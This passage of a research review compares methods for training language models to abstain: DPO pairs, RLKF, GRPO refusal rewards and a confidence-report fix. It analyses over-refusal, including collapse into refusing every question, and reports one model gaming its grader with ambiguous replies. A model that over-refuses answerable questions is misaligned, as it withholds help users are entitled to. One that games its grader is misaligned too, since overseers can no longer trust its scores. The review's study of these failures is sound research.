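The pairs rank the correct answer above "I don't know" for questions the model can answer, and "I don't know" above a wrong answer for questions it can't. The refusal is the same sentence in both, so training on the first kind of pair lowers its probability and training on the second raises it. If the data contain equal numbers of each and the model can't tell the questions apart, these effects cancel. The loss can fall on both kinds only if the model finds features that separate the questions.

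An idealized calculation, which comes from none of the papers, shows how strongly the pairs act on those features. Take a group of questions that look alike to the model, of which a share s are known, and treat answering as a single choice. If m measures how much answering has gained on refusing, the average loss is

−[s log σ(βm) + (1 − s) log σ(−βm)],

which is smallest when σ(βm) = s. After perfect training,

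odds of answering = starting odds × (s ÷ (1 − s))^(1/β).

Supervised tuning on the same group would bring the odds of answering to s ÷ (1 − s). DPO with β at 0.1 instead multiplies the starting odds by that ratio raised to the tenth power. If 60% of the group is known, the odds of answering rise about 58-fold, and if 40% is known, they fall about 58-fold. A model that initially refuses 90% of these questions would end up answering about 86% of them in the first case and almost none in the second. Real training runs stop well before this point, but they move in the same direction.

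The pairs also help when the model spreads its answers over many names, each less probable than the single refusal sentence. Each preference pair compares one name directly with the refusal. If 70% of the group is known, perfect training would multiply each name's odds against the refusal by several thousand, and the model would answer.

### Cheng and colleagues' comparison

Cheng and colleagues ran an early full test of such pairs on Llama-2-7b-chat. They used half of their relabeled TriviaQA data for a supervised warm-up, then sampled several replies from that model to each question in the other half. For known questions, which the original model had answered correctly ten times out of ten, they ranked a correct reply above the refusal. For all other questions, they ranked the refusal above one of the model's wrong replies.

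This design is gentler than supervised tuning on questions the model answers correctly only some of the time. A question it gets right nine times in ten often fails the ten-out-of-ten rule, and supervised tuning then trains the model to refuse it. The preference pair also favors the refusal, but over a wrong answer, so it doesn't directly train the model against the correct one.

They used the pairs in three ways. The first was DPO. The second was best-of-ten selection. They trained a reward model, which scores replies, to give the preferred reply in each pair a higher score. The warmed-up model then generated ten replies to each test question, and they used the reward model to pick one. The third was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that moves the model in small steps towards replies that the reward model scores highly.

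In the table, "rightly refused" means that the model refused a question that had failed the ten-out-of-ten rule. For the preference methods, the paper's results table gives only the sum of wrong answers and wrongful refusals, so the split in the last column is an estimate. All figures are percentages of the TriviaQA test questions.

| Training | Correct | Rightly refused | Wrongly refused or wrong | Split: wrongly refused / wrong |
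|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.4 | 29.6 | 33.1 | – |
| Supervised | 28.6 | 46.2 | 25.3 | 19.2 / 6.0 (reported) |
| DPO | 39.3 | 38.6 | 22.1 | about 11 / 11 |
| Best of ten | 38.4 | 40.6 | 21.0 | about 11 / 10 |
| PPO | 35.9 | 40.6 | 23.5 | about 14 / 10 |

The estimates assume that the models are right whenever they answer a question they used to get right ten times out of ten. On that assumption, the supervised model got just under a third of its answers to the remaining questions right, and the estimates apply the same share to the other models. But the supervised model answered only 8.8 points of the remaining questions, while the DPO model answered 16.4. The extra ones are probably harder, so the DPO model's true wrong rate could be a few points higher.

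DPO produced 10.7 points more correct answers than supervised tuning and roughly 5 points more wrong ones. It also beat the prompt on correct answers and rightful refusals, whereas supervised tuning gave fewer correct answers than the prompt. Cheng and colleagues confirm that DPO reduced wrongful refusals. But they don't report results for the warmed-up model alone, so part of the gain could come from that model having seen only half of the refusal labels.

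Best-of-ten selection nearly matched DPO without changing the warmed-up model. If that model has a 60% chance of refusing a question when sampled, greedy decoding will always refuse, but ten samples will all be refusals only 0.6% of the time. The reward model therefore nearly always has an attempted answer to choose from. This method requires generating and scoring ten replies for every question.

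The gains were weaker on Natural Questions, which none of the models had trained on. DPO raised correct answers from 15.9% with supervised tuning to 20.9%, but rightful refusals fell from 54.0% to 45.6%. Wrong answers and wrongful refusals together rose by 3.4 points. Wrong answers probably rose by at least that much, since DPO is unlikely to have made wrongful refusals more common. PPO gave the most correct answers (23.1%) and the fewest rightful refusals (42.1%). It was also the only one of the three to refuse noticeably fewer questions about ALCUNA's invented entities, 92.7% compared with 98.0% for supervised tuning. The DPO model refused 98.1% of them, so although it refused less on Natural Questions, it did not refuse less when asked about things that don't exist.

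In Cheng and colleagues' supervised variant, a user can change how strictly "known" is defined by adjusting the confidence level. The preference methods don't allow this, so a different definition requires new pairs and another round of training. Under the ten-out-of-ten rule, the supervised variant rightly refused more questions than any of the preference models but answered fewer correctly, only 15.4% on Natural Questions.

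DPO worked this well only with an added supervised loss. DPO alone sometimes left the model unable to reproduce the refusal sentence accurately, so Cheng and colleagues added the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred reply, multiplied by 0.01. This raised the truthful rate (correct answers plus rightful refusals) from 66.1%, slightly below the prompt's 66.9%, to 77.9%. Larger weights gave between 75.6% and 76.7%. Grading may explain some of the lower rate without the added loss, because the grader recognized refusals by their fixed wording and would have counted a garbled refusal as a wrong answer. When they labeled a question as known if at least half of the samples were correct, the model produced the refusal sentence reliably, and the added loss lowered the truthful rate from 74.3% to 72.4%.

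### RLKF as a baseline in 2026

*Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) proposed another preference-based method, reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF). Two years later, Gao and colleagues used it as a baseline for their own method, KARL. Their version of RLKF used DPO on pairs that rank answers, refusals and errors by how consistently the model had answered before training. The training questions came from Natural Questions, so the other three tests measure how well the behavior transfers. BioASQ contains biomedical questions. Each cell gives the correct, wrong and refused rates in percent.

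| Model and test | Untuned | Refusal-aware tuning | RLKF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 24.8 / 18.4 / 56.8 | 28.7 / 40.6 / 30.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 71.6 / 27.1 / 1.3 | 55.4 / 8.7 / 35.9 | 57.6 / 19.2 / 23.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BioASQ | 55.8 / 43.9 / 0.3 | 27.9 / 6.5 / 65.6 | 43.3 / 29.1 / 27.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Challenge | 81.7 / 18.0 / 0.3 | 10.3 / 1.9 / 87.8 | 54.9 / 39.9 / 5.2 |
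| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 | 9.3 / 3.3 / 87.4 | 24.9 / 31.9 / 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 49.7 / 33.3 / 17.0 | 35.4 / 4.5 / 60.1 | 41.7 / 56.6 / 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BioASQ | 43.2 / 35.0 / 21.8 | 22.7 / 2.1 / 75.2 | 35.3 / 57.7 / 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 88.0 / 11.1 / 0.9 | 52.6 / 2.4 / 45.0 | 85.1 / 10.7 / 4.2 |

RLKF gave more correct answers than refusal-aware tuning in all eight rows, but in six of them it added more wrong answers than correct ones. For Llama on Natural Questions, correct answers rose by 3.9 points and wrong answers by 22.2 points. The other two rows are for ARC-Challenge, where refusal-aware tuning had made the models decline a large share of questions they could answer.

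In three rows, RLKF produced more wrong answers than the untuned model. On ARC-Challenge, Llama's correct rate fell by 26.8 points while its refusals rose by only 4.9, so most of the lost answers became errors. Qwen almost stopped refusing TriviaQA questions but also got fewer of them right. The training seems to have damaged the models' ability to answer rather than made them over-refuse. The DPO loss allows this because it never requires the preferred reply to become likely.

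RLKF's clear success was with Qwen on Natural Questions, the dataset Qwen was trained on. It raised correct answers by 1.9 points over the untuned model and reduced wrong answers by 12.6 points. Qwen's results on the other datasets suggest that the balance between these two changes depended on the kind of question.

These results may understate what the method can do. Gao and colleagues used a learning rate six times that of Cheng and colleagues and a batch size of 8 pairs instead of 64. They also searched over batch sizes for the reinforcement-learning methods in their comparison but list a single setting for DPO, so they may have tuned DPO less.

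### Four cases when the model has documents

A model that looks up documents can answer a question if it knows the answer or if the retrieved text contains it. In *Divide-Then-Align*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) built preference pairs to cover both cases. They sampled the model's answers without documents to test what it knew, and asked GPT-4o whether three retrieved Wikipedia passages contained or implied the answer. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 examples, compared with 76 for searching the passages for the answer's exact words.

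| Model knows the answer | Passages contain it | Preferred reply | Rejected replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Correct answer | Refusal |
| Yes | No | Correct answer | Refusal; wrong answer given with the passages |
| No | Yes | Correct answer | Refusal; wrong answers given with and without the passages |
| No | No | Refusal | Wrong answers given with and without the passages; the correct answer |

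In the last row, where neither source has the answer, Sun and colleagues make the unusual choice of ranking the refusal above the correct answer as well as above wrong ones, because they don't want to encourage lucky guesses. If the label is mistaken and the model did partly know the answer, the pair trains it to withhold a correct answer.

The training objective is a weighted sum of a DPO loss on the preference pairs, a supervised loss, and a classification loss. Sun and colleagues describe the DPO loss as the standard one, but their printed formula compares the raw log-probabilities of the two replies and leaves out the reference model. The supervised loss trains the model to produce the preferred reply, because they had noticed that DPO mostly makes rejected replies less likely instead of making preferred ones more likely. The classification loss trains the model to predict which of the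 four cases a question belongs to. In their experiments on training data size, the supervised loss had a weight of 1 and the classification loss 0.5, so the supervised loss counted for far more than in Cheng and colleagues' version.

They started from models that other researchers had tuned to answer despite irrelevant passages and that rarely or never refused. The test mixed 3,000 questions from the question sets Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. The rates below are calculated from the scores Sun and colleagues report for each kind of question. About 34% of the test questions could not be answered by either the model or the passages, and any answer to one of these counts as wrong here, even if it happens to be correct.

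| Llama-2-7B version | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.2% | 53.8% | 0% |
| All three losses | 41.9% | 22.1% | 36.0% |
| Without the DPO loss | 25.5% | 12.1% | 62.4% |
| Without the supervised loss | 35.9% | 62.5% | 1.6% |
| Without the classification loss | 41.8% | 24.2% | 34.0% |
| Without the pairs that reject wrong answers | 45.1% | 38.6% | 16.3% |
| Supervised tuning, with three worked examples in the prompt | 41.5% | 29.9% | 28.6% |

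Adding the DPO loss to the other two losses raised correct answers by 16.4 points and wrong ones by 10.0. Compared with the starting model, the full method gave 4.3 points fewer correct answers and 31.7 points fewer wrong ones. The same comparison gives similar results for the two other starting models. For a Llama-2-13B model, correct answers fell by 2.3 points and wrong ones by 22.2. For a Llama-3-8B model, correct answers rose by 2.6 points and wrong ones fell by 30.5.

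Removing the supervised loss hurt the model most. It almost stopped refusing and gave fewer correct answers than the starting model. Cheng and colleagues' results without the added loss are consistent with this, as are some of the RLKF results, though Gao and colleagues don't mention whether they added a supervised loss. The classification loss made little difference.

The pairs in which a wrong answer loses hold errors down. Without them, correct answers rose by 3.2 points and wrong answers by 16.5. The remaining pairs only compare correct answers with refusals, some favoring the answer and others the refusal, so the model can still prefer a wrong answer to both.

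The bottom row of the table weakens the case for preference training. When Sun and colleagues tuned a model on the preferred replies alone, it answered about 25% of questions correctly and 11% wrongly, and refused 64%. Adding three worked examples to its prompt, two showing answers and one showing a refusal, raised correct answers to 41.5%, almost the same as with the full method. The supervised model could evidently answer some of the questions it had been refusing. The full method still gave 7.8 points fewer wrong answers.

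Accurate labels mattered as much as the losses. When Sun and colleagues labeled questions as answerable based only on the model's own knowledge, the model answered 21.5% correctly and 28.9% incorrectly. Labeling based only on the passages gave 32.5% correct and 19.2% incorrect. In both cases, the pairs taught the model to refuse questions it could have answered. DPO can make refusal less likely only on questions the trainer has correctly labeled as answerable.

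Raising the share of refusal examples in the training set to 70% also improved refusals without much harm to the answers, but above 70% the model refused too often and gave fewer correct answers. In the experiments on training-set size, 70% of the training examples were questions that neither source could answer, about twice their share of the test, which helps explain why the model refused so much without the DPO loss.

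### Ranking any attempt above a refusal

Cheng et al. and Sun et al. ranked only correct answers above a refusal. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël et al. (2026) used a stricter rule against refusing. They paired each of 100 questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia, with six sets of ten passages. Three sets included the passage with the answer, and the other three contained only distractors. Four open models replied to every question with every set, and a language model labeled the replies.

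If the passages contain the answer, the rule ranks any attempted answer above a refusal, then compares attempts by how well the passages support them, whether they are correct, and whether they are complete. Otherwise, it ranks a refusal above any attempt. Like a reward that scores a refusal below a wrong answer, this rule favors guessing whenever the passages contain the answer.

The rule could often rank a flawed attempt above a refusal. When the models saw only the passage with the answer, they attempted 81.2% of the questions, but only 67.2% of replies were fully supported, correct and complete, so about one attempt in six fell short in some way. Of the 1,220 pairs the procedure produced, 610 rank an attempt above a refusal, 347 rank a refusal above an attempt, and 263 compare two attempts.

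Franzone and colleagues then trained language models with DPO on these pairs and 1,600 others from a general benchmark, ContextualJudgeBench, and measured how often each model scored the better reply higher. The table gives results on the part of the benchmark that compares answers with refusals. Each figure is based on roughly 50 pairs.

| Model | Ranks the answer higher when the passages support one: before → after | Ranks the refusal higher when they don't: before → after |
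|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 74.4% → 93.0% | 30.0% → 78.0% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 93.0% → 93.0% | 32.0% → 68.0% |
| SFR-8B | 88.6% → 93.2% | 32.0% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81.8% → 93.2% | 20.0% → 60.0% |
| Phi4-mini | 81.8% → 90.9% | 30.0% → 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 90.5% → 92.9% | 32.0% → 42.0% |

The second column rose or stayed level for all six models. It would have fallen as the third rose if training had only made the models favor refusals more, so they got better at telling when a refusal was appropriate.

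Reply length complicates training on such pairs. In the legal data, refusals averaged 11 or 12 tokens (word fragments), while the attempted answers they were paired with averaged 94 to 104. DPO uses the log-probability of a whole reply, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If each token has a log-probability of −0.5, an 11-token refusal scores −5.5 and a 94-token answer −47, so the refusal has the higher raw score whatever the passages contain. The reference model in the DPO loss cancels this initial gap, but changes during training also add up over tokens. Shifting every token's log-probability by 0.05 moves the long answer's score by 4.7 and the refusal's by only 0.55, so the model can fit a pair mostly by changing the probability of the long reply.

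Franzone and colleagues rewrote the refusals and other rejected replies to match the preferred answers in length and structure. Ministral-8B correctly ranked 59.3% of the legal test pairs before training, 61.9% after training on the original legal pairs, and 81.8% after training on the rewritten ones. The test pairs had been rewritten in the same way, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with that style.

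Franzone and colleagues also compared DPO with supervised tuning on the preferred replies from the same data. On ContextualJudgeBench, supervised tuning raised Ministral-8B's ranking accuracy by 3.5 points and DPO raised it by 15.9. The comparison favors DPO because the test measures what its loss trains, which is whether one reply scores higher than another. They did not test whether the models also generate better answers or refuse fewer answerable questions, and they leave that to future work.

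## What happens when every refusal gets the same reward or penalty?

Training on preference pairs requires deciding in advance which questions count as known and which replies the model learns from. In reinforcement learning with automatic grading, the model keeps answering the training questions as its abilities change, and a grader scores each new reply. The simplest design gives every refusal the same score, so the trainer needs no list of known questions. In theory, that score sets the confidence threshold above which the model answers. In practice, some training runs roughly match this prediction, and others produce a model that refuses everything.

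### Scoring each reply against its group

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each question, the model generates a group of replies, often eight. A grader gives each reply a reward, and the algorithm converts it into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the rewards in the group).

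Training makes replies with a positive advantage more probable and replies with a negative advantage less probable. To limit the change, the algorithm caps how much a single update can gain by changing a reply's probability. A penalty called the KL anchor also limits it, and this penalty grows as the model moves away from a frozen copy of its starting version. If all the replies in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

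The example below has eight replies to one question, of which one is correct, three are wrong and four are refusals. It compares a right-or-wrong reward with the three-way reward of +1, 0 and −1 used in *TruthRL*.

| Reply | Number in group | Right-or-wrong: reward → advantage | Three-way: reward → advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +1 → +2.65 | +1 → +1.89 |
| Wrong | 3 | −1 → −0.38 | −1 → −1.13 |
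| Refusal | 4 | −1 → −0.38 | 0 → +0.38 |

With a right-or-wrong reward, no group can make refusals more probable. If the group contains a correct answer, refusals become less probable along with wrong answers. If it contains none, all the rewards are equal and nothing changes. This is why refusals vanished in the two-way runs.

The three-way reward penalizes refusals only in groups where correct answers outnumber wrong ones, which is the 50% answering threshold applied to a small sample. In the example, the average reward is −0.25, so a refusal scores above average and training favors it. *TruthRL* instead describes the reward as penalizing refusals in every group that contains a refusal and at least one correct answer. The paper reports that refusals in such groups became rarer as training went on. This is compatible with the arithmetic, because correct answers are always reinforced most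 strongly and may come to outnumber wrong ones.

With a refusal reward of −0.5, the same group's average reward is also −0.5, so the update neither encourages nor discourages refusals. This matches the 25% threshold, since one of the four attempted answers is correct.

When a group has few replies, training can easily push the model the wrong way. Suppose the model is right in 60% of its attempts at a question, and five of its eight replies attempt an answer. Wrong answers outnumber correct ones in about 32% of such groups, and training then favors refusing a question that the model should answer. These errors average out only over many groups.

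### What the three-way reward achieved

*TruthRL* trained on CRAG and tested on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions each take several steps to answer. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and refused, averaged over the four test sets.

| Model and setting | Untrained | Right-or-wrong reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|
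| Qwen2.5-7B, no documents | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no documents | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |

The three-way reward lowered the share of wrong answers by 32 to 49 points. The share of correct answers fell by about one point in two settings and by 4.1 points in another, but rose by 6.7 points for Llama with documents.

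Comparing the result with the untrained model understates the number of wrongful refusals, though. The right-or-wrong column shows how many questions the same model can get right if it always tries. Compared with that column, the three-way reward lowered correct answers by 5.7 to 10.3 points and wrong answers by 28.9 to 57.7 points, a tradeoff most users would accept.

Without documents, Llama refused about as often after this training (48.5%) as after R-Tuning (46.6%). But its share of correct answers was 11.1 percentage points higher and its share of wrong answers 13.0 points lower, so it was much better at choosing which questions to refuse. This behavior also carried over to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The R-Tuning baseline refused 91.3% of the problems, while the model trained with the three-way reward refused 2.7% and got 84.6% right, slightly more than the 83.0% it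 got before this training.

On CRAG questions that name the candidate answers, such as which of two things is larger, correct answers rose from 49.5% to 68.9% and wrong ones fell from 39.8% to 16.5%. On a subset of CRAG that almost no method could answer, the trained model refused 84.5% of the questions and got the rest wrong.

### Raising and lowering the refusal reward

The same researchers varied the refusal reward on CRAG. The neutral run matches their result for Llama with documents. The rates of correct answers below are calculated from the scores they report.

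| Refusal reward | Answering threshold | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Changing the reward for refusing from 0 to −0.5 made the model attempt 8.6 points more questions, but correct answers rose by only 1.1 points, while wrong ones rose by 7.5. Correct answers made up about 13% of the net increase. If the model had followed both thresholds exactly, between 25% and 50% of the extra answers would have been correct.

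*TruthRL* concludes that the neutral reward works best. Its main score is the correct rate minus the wrong rate, which is what the neutral reward trains for, so the comparison favors that run. If the score also gives half a point for each refusal, the +0.5 run wins, with 51.6 points per 100 questions against 49.2 for the neutral run. But if each refusal loses half a point, the neutral run still beats the −0.5 run, by 25.2 to 23.1. So the penalized model did slightly worse even on the scoring used to train it, although the two-point gap could be noise.

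Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of rewards in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, training two small open models with GRPO. Their main test was MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, to which they added "I don't know" as a fifth option. The thresholds in the table follow from their rewards of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The two right-hand columns give the percentages of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and refused.

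| Refusal reward | Answering threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The thresholds explain much of this pattern. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so with a refusal reward of −0.5 refusing is never better than guessing, and neither model refused anything. Granite got 46.8% of the questions right without the fifth option, and its refusals jumped from 7% to 78% when the threshold rose from 37.5% to 50%. A model that could not tell easy questions from hard ones would switch from answering everything to refusing everything once the threshold passed its accuracy. Granite could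 tell them apart to some extent, since the few answers it still gave at a reward of 0 were right about 70% of the time. Qwen's accuracy was 67.5%, above all four thresholds, and its refusals rose more gradually.

Jha and colleagues conclude that refusal rewards between about −0.25 and 0.3 reduce wrong answers on multiple-choice tests without a severe loss of accuracy. Their table doesn't support this for Granite, which lost two thirds of its correct answers at a reward of 0 and all of them at 0.3. At 0.3, Qwen's correct and wrong answers each fell by about 17 points. At 0, its correct answers fell 9.7 points below the untrained model's, and its wrong answers didn't fall. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences under about ten points are unreliable.

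The refusal reward has no effect if the model never refuses. On MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems with open-ended answers, the untrained Granite refused 0.03% of the time. At that rate, about one in 400 groups of eight responses contains a refusal. After training with a refusal reward of −0.25, the model never refused, and it got 66% of the problems right and 34% wrong.

Jha and colleagues first tuned Granite on data in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know", so that it would sometimes refuse during reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning with a refusal reward of −0.5, the model got 35% of the MATH problems right and 26% wrong, and refused 39%. They say this halved the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by about 10 points, which is true relative to the untrained model. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, the share of right answers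 fell by 31 points and the share of wrong answers by 8.

In another version, they relabeled the questions the model got wrong, as in R-Tuning, which made about 60% of the supervised targets refusals. They then tried twelve refusal rewards on MATH, five of which appear here.

| Refusal reward | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.95 | 25.2% | 69.4% | 5.4% |
| −0.8 | 32.4% | 60.0% | 7.6% |
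| −0.5 | 21.3% | 33.7% | 44.4% |
| −0.25 | 8.6% | 10.1% | 81.2% |
| 0 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 96.1% |

No setting brought correct answers back to the untrained model's 46%. Even when the penalty for refusing was almost as large as the penalty for an error, the model mostly replaced refusals with wrong answers. Jha and colleagues think the large share of refusals in the supervised data did damage that reinforcement learning could not undo.

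### How refusals take over early in training

Neutral refusal rewards can also fail without any supervised stage. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions with a reward of +1 for correct answers, 0 for refusals and −1 for wrong answers. Early in training, refusals rose quickly while correct answers fell. The researchers call this the abstention trap.

To find the cause, they sampled eight replies to each question in Natural Questions and TriviaQA from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They looked only at groups of replies with at least one refusal and at least one other kind of reply, since only these affect refusals. The most common groups contained only wrong answers and refusals. Refusing always scores above average in these groups, so they all push the model toward refusing.

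Dividing by the standard deviation makes this push surprisingly strong. In a group of seven wrong answers and one refusal, the refusal's advantage is +2.65 whether a refusal scores 0, −0.5 or even −0.99, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the gap between the two rewards. A flat penalty on refusals therefore does nothing in the groups that cause the problem, unless it makes refusing as bad as a wrong answer. A smaller penalty works only through groups that also contain a correct answer.

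A group of eight replies is more likely to lack a correct answer when the question is hard. If all eight attempt an answer and each has a 40% chance of being right, fewer than 2% of groups contain no correct answer. If each has a 10% chance, 43% of groups contain none. Hard questions therefore supply most of the groups that favor refusing, and the model may learn from them to refuse easier questions too.

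Gao and colleagues repeated the training with batch sizes of 64, 128 and 256. Correct answers dropped early in all three runs with the flat reward, and with batches of 64 the model soon refused every question. Every reply then earned 0, so every advantage was zero and learning stopped. They don't explain why the smallest batch did worst. A chance run of refusals would do more harm with smaller batches, because each update is based on fewer questions and there are more updates per pass through the data.

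For their main comparison, they chose the batch size by a search, so the figures below come from models that had not collapsed. Changes in correct answers are relative to the untrained models.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B: correct / wrong / refused (%) | Change in correct | Qwen2.5-7B: correct / wrong / refused (%) | Change in correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | −3.8 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 | −11.1 |
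| TriviaQA | 61.4 / 6.3 / 32.3 | −10.2 | 39.2 / 8.6 / 52.2 | −10.5 |
| BioASQ | 39.0 / 4.0 / 57.0 | −16.8 | 25.2 / 7.0 / 67.8 | −18.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 71.9 / 10.0 / 18.1 | −9.8 | 83.6 / 8.2 / 8.2 | −4.4 |

The flat reward gave more correct answers than refusal-aware tuning in all eight comparisons. For Llama, it also gave fewer wrong answers on every test except ARC-Challenge. But both models lost more correct answers than the *TruthRL* models did. The two studies used different training questions, and Gao and colleagues limited replies to 64 tokens without step-by-step reasoning, so we can't attribute this difference to one cause.

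Their grading also prevents one way of cheating the three-way reward. When a language model alone sorted replies into correct, wrong and refused, the trained model learned to give ambiguous replies, which the grader counted as correct if they contained the answer and as refusals otherwise. The researchers therefore check for refusal phrases first and send only the remaining replies to the grader.

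### Why a collapsed model doesn't recover

The KL anchor is supposed to stop a model from drifting this far. Che and colleagues show mathematically why it doesn't.

Let y be the chance that the model attempts an answer to a question, and let v be the log-odds of attempting, log(y ÷ (1 − y)). Let m be the average reward for attempting, which is p − (1 − p)t if the model is right with probability p and a wrong answer costs t. Refusing scores 0, so the average reward on the question is ym. A small change in v changes y by y(1 − y) times as much, which gives

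push from the reward = y(1 − y) × m

pull from the anchor = y(1 − y) × β(v₀ − v),

where v₀ is the starting value of v and β is the weight of the anchor. Both forces contain the factor y(1 − y). It is 0.25 when the model attempts half the time, about 0.01 when it attempts 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it attempts 0.01% of the time. As the model approaches total refusal, the anchor weakens as fast as the reward signal does.

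Suppose the model gets a question right 40% of the time and a wrong answer loses 1 point, so m is −0.2. Gao and colleagues set β to 0.001. With that β, the anchor balances the reward only after v has fallen by 200, when the chance of an attempt is effectively zero.

The anchor also penalizes total refusal very little. If the starting model attempts a question 88% of the time, always refusing it produces a KL divergence of log(1 ÷ 0.12), or about 2.1. Multiplied by a β of 0.001, that is a penalty of about 0.002 points of reward, compared with the 0.2 points per attempt that the model avoids losing by refusing. Che and colleagues note that the KL divergence isn't symmetrical. Measuring it in the opposite direction would make the penalty grow without limit as the model stopped answering, but standard training doesn't do this.

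A model that is right 40% of the time should refuse this question under this scoring. Wrongful refusals happen on other questions, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. Che and colleagues prove that if each question had its own adjustable v, the model would learn to answer the questions where answering has a higher expected reward than refusing, and refuse the rest, apart from a narrow band around the threshold. With shared parameters, losses on hard questions can make the model less likely to answer easy ones.

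In their analysis, collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average, so the model's average accuracy is below the answering threshold.
- The model bases its decision on a shared signal with a limited range, which can't separate the questions sharply.
- Refusal is one of the replies that the model can choose during training.

As the model stops answering, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, and its distance from zero shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time. A developer who watches only the average reward would see steady improvement.

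Che and colleagues tested the theory by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B on a deliberately unfavorable mix of questions. On 80% of them, the model was right 15% to 35% of the time, and on the other 20%, it was right at least 90% of the time. The answering threshold was 82%. They restricted the first token of each reply to two choices, answer or refuse, so they could measure the chance of answering directly. They also used a version of group scoring that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, to rule out that division as the cause.

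On 500 held-out easy questions, the model's median chance of answering fell from 100% to under 1% within ten training steps in all three runs. The model still knew the answers, since it got 94% to 97% of these questions right throughout training when the researchers forced it to reply. In a control, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, and the median stayed at 100%. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward signal was zero and the anchor's pull was nearly zero.

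A single run with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 also collapsed within ten steps. It refused almost everything for about 6,000 steps, which is longer than most training runs, and then began answering again. Its median chance of answering the easy questions rose from about 56% before training to 100% at the end, but the average reached only 65%, so it still refused many of them.

### When the penalty loses its meaning

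Group scoring can also change the threshold that the trainer chose. Suppose a wrong answer loses 4.5 points, which sets the threshold at 82%, and a group of eight contains seven refusals and one answer. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the answer an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the size of the penalty. These groups therefore push a model that is right 70% of the time toward answering, although the chosen penalty makes refusing the better choice. In effect, the penalty is 1 and the threshold is 50%. Che and colleagues confirmed this for penalties of 1, 2, 4.5 and 9 by averaging over every possible group.

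The distortion applies when attempts are so rare that a group seldom contains more than one, as happens when a model collapses into refusing. A group has no effect if all eight replies are refusals, which happens in 99.2% of groups when the model answers 0.1% of the time. Discarding those groups and sampling new ones doesn't help much, because the rarer usable groups are, the more replies it takes to find one.

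This distortion does not affect a penalty of 1, as in *TruthRL*. Che and colleagues give that as one reason why *TruthRL* avoided runaway refusal, and suggest that its training questions also may not have met the condition about average losses. The figures only partly support this second explanation. With documents, the Llama model that always answered got 60.3% of CRAG right, so answering everything gained points. Without documents it got 42.8% right, so answering everything lost points, yet the model with the three-way reward still refused only 45.0% of the questions.

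Average accuracy does seem to predict heavy refusal in other experiments. Granite got 46.8% right on MedMCQA and refused 78% of the questions when the threshold was 50%, while Qwen3-4B got 67.5% right and refused 16%. In Gao and colleagues' study, Llama and Qwen models tuned to answer every question got 40.0% and 30.1% of Natural Questions right. With the flat reward, Llama refused 53.6% and Qwen refused 83.0%. A trainer can estimate this accuracy before starting, and if it is below the threshold, collapse is a real risk.

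### Training a confidence report instead

To fix this, Che and colleagues remove refusals from training. The model must answer every question and report a confidence c between 0 and 1. After training, the developer replaces any answer whose confidence is below a chosen threshold with a refusal.

Let Y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The training score is

αY + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where α is the weight on correctness. The rest of the formula is highest on average when c equals the model's true chance of being right, so it trains the model to report that chance accurately. Since the model always gives an answer and a report, it always gets a useful signal, and the factor y(1 − y) never appears.

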